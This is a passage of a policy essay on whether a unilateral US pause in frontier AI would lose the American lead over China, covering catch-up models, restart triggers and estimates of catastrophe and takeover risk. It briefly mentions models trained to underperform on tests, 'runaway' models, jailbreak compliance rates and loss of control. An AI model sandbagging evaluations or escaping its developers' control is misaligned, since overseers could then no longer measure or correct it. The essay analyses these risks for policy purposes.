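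The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues and the other American developers haven't stopped, so the American frontier advances almost as fast as before. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which could slow it for longer than the delay lasts.

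A waiting period slows development more because it applies to every new model. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and that a government agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, under the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it. All of these estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

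A delay would shorten the leader's lead by at most the length of the delay, since China would have weaker American models to learn from in the meantime. Even so, a delay of three and a half to five months could use up most of a six-month lead. Gan tests a similar rule, under which researchers may use only models of a certain age. The leader stays ahead, but catch-up time falls as low as 3.9 months, compared with 9.9 at full speed. Such rules slow the leader most in the later stages, when each new model would have sped up research the most, and that gives the holdout a chance to catch up.

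### How slowly the leader could go without being overtaken

A holdout cannot overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the holdout's own research. When the two are level, the holdout has nothing left to copy and advances only by its own work, so a leader that matches that speed stays in front. In Gan's constant-speed version, the gap moves towards

resting gap = (leader's speed − holdout's own research) / d

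where d is again the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the result is positive, the lead settles there. If it is negative, the holdout eventually passes. With the middle inputs:

| Leader's speed, as a share of normal | Research computing power it needs, as a share of normal | What happens to a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Gone after 8 months |
| 25% | 6% | Gone after 12.5 months |
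| 50% | 25% | Gone after 34 months |
| 53% | 29% | Shrinks towards zero without reaching it |
| 75% | 56% | Settles at 2.8 months of progress |

If the leader moves at quarter speed instead of halting, it needs only 6% of its usual research computing power, and its lead lasts 50% longer.

Gan's calibration gives a much lower threshold. The leader could put just 0.86% of its total computing power into improving its models, compared with half at full speed, and never be overtaken. The holdout's own research runs at 0.131 of the leader's full-speed pace. By the square-root rule, matching that pace takes 0.131², or 1.72%, of the computing power the leader uses for research at full speed, which is 0.86% of its total. A leader that went down to 0.5% would fall behind after about 20 months.

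The 0.86% threshold is too unreliable to plan around. The 0.131 behind it follows from the assumption that catching up takes 12 months, and squaring it magnifies any error. If the holdout's research were twice as fast as Gan assumes, the threshold would be four times as high. Parrack's ratio gives about 14% for the same company, nearly 17 times Gan's figure. Parrack's estimate also doesn't need the square-root rule, because two equally capable developers with equal computing power for research should progress at about the same speed whatever the exponent. If China pooled its chips and cut the ratio to 2:1, the threshold would rise to 25%.

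A leader at the threshold would also end up with almost no catch-up time. In Gan's scenario, a 2.5% research share always leaves the leader at least 2.9 months, and a 5% share combined with much more safety research always leaves it at least 4.5 months. The true shares are probably much higher, but under any calibration the leader would need some margin above the threshold.

### A state that joins and leaves later

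China might also join a pause and then leave it. The later it left, the less time it would need to catch up, because it would keep accumulating chips in the meantime. The next table gives the catch-up time from the day China leaves. Gan calculated the first two columns, with computing power doubling every six months. The last column uses the middle inputs and assumes that China adds chips only from its own factories.

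| Departure | Gan's main case | Gan's holdout with stronger research of its own | Middle inputs, Chinese-made chips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.0 months | 7.6 months | 8.1 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 4.6 months | 7.4 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 2.6 months | 6.9 months |

China would close the gap much more slowly if it couldn't buy foreign chips. An agreement might weaken that protection, because China could well ask for access to chips as a condition of joining.

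A state that joins the pause and leaves late is still far better for the leader than one that never joins. In Gan's main case, a state that never joins passes the frozen frontier in month 12, while one that complies for two years and then leaves passes it around month 30. The danger is that a state leaves secretly. The leader then stays ahead only if it notices and restarts in less time than the state needs to catch up. If restarting takes three months, the leader would have to notice within nine months of a departure at the start of the pause, 5.6 months of one after a year, and 2.7 months of one after two years.

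Inspections that are fast enough in the first month can therefore become too slow later. In Gan's example, a secret programme begins in month 12 and inspectors find it ten months later. They would have met a one-year standard but been more than a month too late. An agreement could require faster detection each year or schedule an earlier restart.

### Signs that the estimate is wrong

tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the question to ask is what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down, and a pause would begin to answer it. With the middle inputs, China's best models should be 4.2 months short of the frozen American ones after two months, and 2.6 months short after four. They should also be slowing down, to about 80% of the old pace by the third month. If they were still improving at the full pace, the six-month lead would last only six months.

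Such readings would be inconclusive at first, because two months into a pause the pessimistic and middle cases are only two months apart, about the margin of error for a single model. Officials would need several models and several private tests to tell which case they were in.

Developers' own claims would be a bad trigger for restarting development. A government that had believed Moonshot's July claim for Kimi K3, which McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations disputed, would have restarted months too early. A developer could also hide a model's abilities by training it to do badly on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this in American models by training the models further on the tested tasks. Outsiders could do the same with Chinese models as long as Chinese developers publish the weights.

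If those developers stopped publishing weights, or released no flagship model for four or five months, it would be safest to assume that their unreleased models had kept improving at the last measured pace. A shorter gap between flagship releases means little, since there was a two-month gap this autumn.

Monitoring chips would give earlier warning than monitoring models. CSIS thinks China could possibly keep up even as American clusters grow to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. Satellite images could show some of the construction China would need to do so. A site with Huawei chips equivalent in computing power to 100,000 H100s might draw 450 megawatts, compared with 286 megawatts at Horinger. Clear evidence that China is pooling chips should bring the restart forward by about a month and a half.

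Good evidence that someone had stolen the leader's best weights would justify ordering a restart that day.

### The reading that should trigger a restart

The trigger has to allow for the time a restart takes and for models the holdout hasn't released. With the middle inputs and a three-month restart, the leader must order the restart about five months into the pause, when China's best model is 1.8 months behind the frozen frontier. If that model is unreleased and two months ahead of the best public one, China's public models are still 3.3 months behind the frontier. If officials waited for the public models to come within 1.8 months, the restart would finish two months after China had passed the frontier.

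The government could therefore safely wait until private tests of public models showed a gap of about 3.3 months, or about four months if it wanted a month's margin for error. With the pessimistic inputs, acting at 3.3 months would be roughly ten days too late. Preparation would give the government more time than better measurement would. If developers kept their clusters tested and a half-trained model saved, and could restart in one month instead of three, the government could wait until the measured gap fell to 1.8 months.

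The leader would not need to restart at full speed, either. At 70% of its normal pace, which takes about half its usual research computing power, it would slowly build a lead of about two months and keep it.

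## Whether relative lead or absolute capability should decide

A government that restarts AI development just before China catches up is treating the loss of its lead as the worst thing a pause could cause. Many supporters of a pause are more afraid that anyone, in any country, will build an AI system that its makers cannot control. They would judge a pause by how long it delays such a system, so they could consider it a success even if the government lost its lead.

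### The case for keeping the lead

In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Bessent had called this America's "biggest risk" on AI in June (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Amodei expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. He thinks that if they got through those risks safely, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

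Anthropic argues that the countries with the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it. It also expects AI to make repression easier, because a government would need fewer people for surveillance. An army could put a new AI capability into the field within weeks. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. Instead, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This is good evidence that even a few months' lead can matter, at least in cybersecurity.

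Anthropic therefore wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead that long would also allow a longer pause. If the catch-up time stayed at 1.35 times the lag, China would need 16 to 32 months to close the gap, or somewhat less if the longer lead came from cutting off distillation.

Anthropic also argues that a lead gives developers room to work on safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing forward. Anthropic adds that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In a government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But that test measures how easily people can misuse a model, and is weak evidence of whether its developer can control it. OpenAI's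 runaway models in July suggest that American developers have not solved the problem of control either.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, has gone much further than Amodei, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

### The case for delaying the danger

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants to prevent anyone from building existentially dangerous AI, meaning AI that could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it, until developers know with high confidence how to build it safely. By that standard, a system that nobody can control is equally bad whether the United States or China builds it.

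In an example from the AI Futures Project, going at full speed from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation that capped the risk could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last. He would pause now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. The group's fuller plan would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

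Lifland still treats the lead as a limit on how far to slow down. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would restart development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei would let democracies slow down by up to the size of their lead. Both would use the lead for safety, but they disagree about whether to begin with a full stop and how bad it would be to slow down too much.

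### How much delay a unilateral pause can buy

If only the leader pauses, the first dangerous system arrives when the holdout builds it or when the leader restarts and builds it, whichever comes first. Let P be the length of the pause and T the catch-up time. Let D be how far the dangerous system lies beyond the leader's best model, in months of the leader's normal progress, and v the holdout's own research speed as a fraction of the leader's. Then

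delay = the smaller of P and (T + D/v − D)

The second term is the most delay that a unilateral pause of any length can produce. With the middle inputs, T is 8.1 months and v is 0.53. If China pooled its chips at the start, T would be 6.5 months and v about 0.71.

| Distance to the dangerous system | Arrival without a pause | Arrival if only China keeps working | Longest possible delay | Longest possible delay if China pools its chips |
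|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Month 1 | Month 10 | 9 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | Month 6 | Month 19 | 13 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 31 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 24 months | Month 24 | Month 53 | 29 months | 16 months |

Suppose the United States is six months from building a dangerous system when it pauses for a year. China passes the frozen American models in month 8. The United States restarts in month 12, overtakes China around month 16 and reaches the dangerous level in month 18, just before China would have. The United States loses the lead for about eight months, but the dangerous system arrives a year later than it would have without the pause.

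If China pools its chips, it reaches the dangerous level of capability first, in month 15. The pause still delays the danger by nine months, but its last three months add no delay and only let China get there first. In this case, a government that cared only about delay would have no reason to pause for more than nine months.

A pause can also end the leader's advantage while barely delaying the dangerous system. Suppose the system is one month away and China steals the leader's best weights on the first day of the pause. China then builds the system in just under two months, less than a month later than American developers would have built it without the pause. A very narrow pause, such as Anthropic's six-week training delay, has little downside but also little benefit.

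These figures are based on constant speeds for both sides. When computing power grows during a pause, the delay is shorter than the pause. In Gan's 36-month example, the leader finishes in month 39.6 instead of month 18, a delay of less than 22 months. The same pause would cause a delay of only ten months against the stronger holdout that Parrack's ratio implies, with equally fast growth in chips.

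### Catastrophe risk in Gan's model

Delay is useful only if someone uses the time to make AI safer, and Gan tries to calculate how much safer. In the model, either country's AI can cause a catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control. Using a powerful model carries some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds more. Safety research reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan assumes the holdout learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

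The table gives the chance of a catastrophe under several American policies while the holdout keeps racing. In the middle column, all danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the scale, and in the last column both countries continue until they reach it.

| American policy | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both countries continue to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
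| 12-month pause, with research chips moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all chips serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of computing power for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% for research, 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may help with research | 87% | 97% |

A year-long American pause cuts the risk from 80% to 29%, but only if developers use it for safety research. If they use all their chips to serve customers, the risk is still 71%. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers it to 27%, hardly better than the American pause alone. In this model, the main advantage of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause. A joint pause of 24 months brings the risk down to 7%, and one of 36 months to 2.3%.

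Two of the slowdowns, a cap on monthly risk and a rule that researchers may use only older models, raise the risk above that of an open race. Without a rival, they would cut the risk from the leader's AI from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. But they slow the leader most near the top of the scale, where the danger is greatest, and this lets the less careful holdout catch up. The chance that the holdout causes the catastrophe rises from 13% to 47% under the cap and to 36% under the older-models rule.

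The AI Futures Project has proposed both kinds of rule, and Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period works in a similar way. Gan's result is a good reason to check such rules against a racing rival, but it may overstate the harm. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late because more capable AI could help with safety research. That benefit is absent from Gan's calibration, in which safety research is equally productive at every level of capability.

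The most important assumption is that the first arrival ends the danger. Gan suggests that the winner might make a "defensive intervention" that stops the other country's AI from causing a catastrophe. If nobody can do that, the year-long pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 94%. The best policy in the table is then the slowest one, which allots 0.85% of computing power to research. This is close to Lifland's plan for a restart if talks fail. But it leaves the leader almost no time to react to a surprise, and the 0.85% figure depends on Gan's assumption that the holdout is very weak.

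Sharing safety research would help far more in that case. If the holdout did as much safety research as the leader normally does, the risk with a year-long pause would fall from 94% to 62%. If it kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. Someone who cares mainly about the lead might hesitate to publish safety research, since it can also reveal how to build better models.

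Gan presents all these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 75% risk for a full-speed leader comes from the AI Futures Project's example. If it were 25%, the risk in a race would be 28%. If the climb up the scale took 36 months instead of 18, the risk would be 87% in a race and 49% with the best-timed American pause. The 29% figure also assumes that China needs a full year to catch up. If it needs eight months, a 12-month pause ends with China ahead, and China may well arrive first.

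### Doubts about the race

The economist Jason Furman doubts that being first matters much outside a few fields. In an interview for *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), he compares frontier models to ever-faster cars, whose top speed matters to racing drivers and hardly anyone else. He also points out that customers can easily switch chatbots, so the leading company may not win most of the market. By that argument, a pause would cost the wider economy less than its opponents claim.

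But Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not work. Amodei and Anthropic worry about these same fields. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies that having superior cyber capabilities for six to nine months "really matters from a national security perspective". Furman's argument therefore supports judging a lost lead field by field, with most attention to cyber capabilities. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also describes Chinese developers as competing in areas other than frontier progress.

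Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, object to the idea of a race because it has no finish line. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. This is a problem for Gan's assumption that the first arrival ends the danger, because the surest ways to make it true would be acts of war. The leader might instead use its advantage to strengthen its defences or bargain for joint limits, but these steps would reduce the danger from a rival's AI without necessarily ending it.

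Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line but still wants the lead. The absence of a finish line weakens the claim that losing the lead would be permanent, but it doesn't show that losing it would be harmless. Even a temporary advantage could do lasting harm if a government used it to cripple infrastructure or win a war.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that leads in AI don't last because knowledge leaks. Their main example is DeepSeek's R1, which followed OpenAI's o1 by four months. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a similar case against removing safety rules to gain speed, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

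But percentage gaps are a poor guide to a lead, and the American lead has lasted when measured in months. American developers kept it by continuing to build better models, which a pause would stop. Abiri's evidence is a good argument against giving up safety rules to gain a month or two, but it gives little reason to think that a long pause would do no harm.

A more durable lead would have to rest on something harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, makes a similar claim about America's advantage in chips. Arbel and Tokson largely agree, since they think a lasting lead in AI would come from chips, data centres and electricity. If they are right, a pause in which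 the US lost its lead in models but kept its lead in compute would do limited damage.

The strongest argument that a lead could last is that AI may improve itself. If each model speeds up work on the next, a few months' head start could grow into an enormous advantage. Arbel and Tokson instead expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity limiting the pace. The evidence is too mixed to rule out either outcome. But AI that improved itself in a runaway process would also be the hardest kind to control. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to override every other source of national strength.

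A large lead might be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites an FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. By that reasoning, Anthropic's 24-month lead could be less stable than a six-month one. China has so far tolerated a large disadvantage in chips without taking such action, though it has not yet had reason to think the contest was about to end.

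### Facts that would bring the two views together

Much of the argument depends on how large the catastrophe risk is. Suppose that racing ahead rules out Chinese dominance, and that such dominance would be exactly as bad as a catastrophe. If a pause cuts the catastrophe risk from 75% to 40%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25% to 60%. The pause is then worth doing as long as the chance of Chinese dominance, given no catastrophe, is below about 58%. If the pause cuts the risk only from 10% to 5%, that limit falls to about 5%. If dominance would be only half as bad as a catastrophe, the pause is always worth doing in the first case, and the limit in the second rises to about 11%.

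Evidence about how close the dangerous system is would also help. If it were two years away, a six-month pause would use up most of the American lead under the middle inputs. China would still be slightly behind, though, and the danger would come six months later. American developers would then have two years to rebuild most of their lead before reaching the dangerous level, so both sides might accept such a pause. If the system were a month away, a pause by the United States alone could gain at most nine months, and Lifland and Amodei would both need Chinese cooperation to get more.

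Leicht and Singer point out that China may not always refuse to slow down. If Beijing concluded that its own models were dangerous and slowed down, the United States would lose less of its lead during a longer pause.

Better security is worth having on either view. In Gan's model, if the United States halved the rate of diffusion and used the extra months to pause longer, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 18%. Anthropic wants to stop distillation to preserve the lead, and the AI Futures Project wants to stop theft partly to make a pause last longer, so they could back many of the same measures.

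Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.
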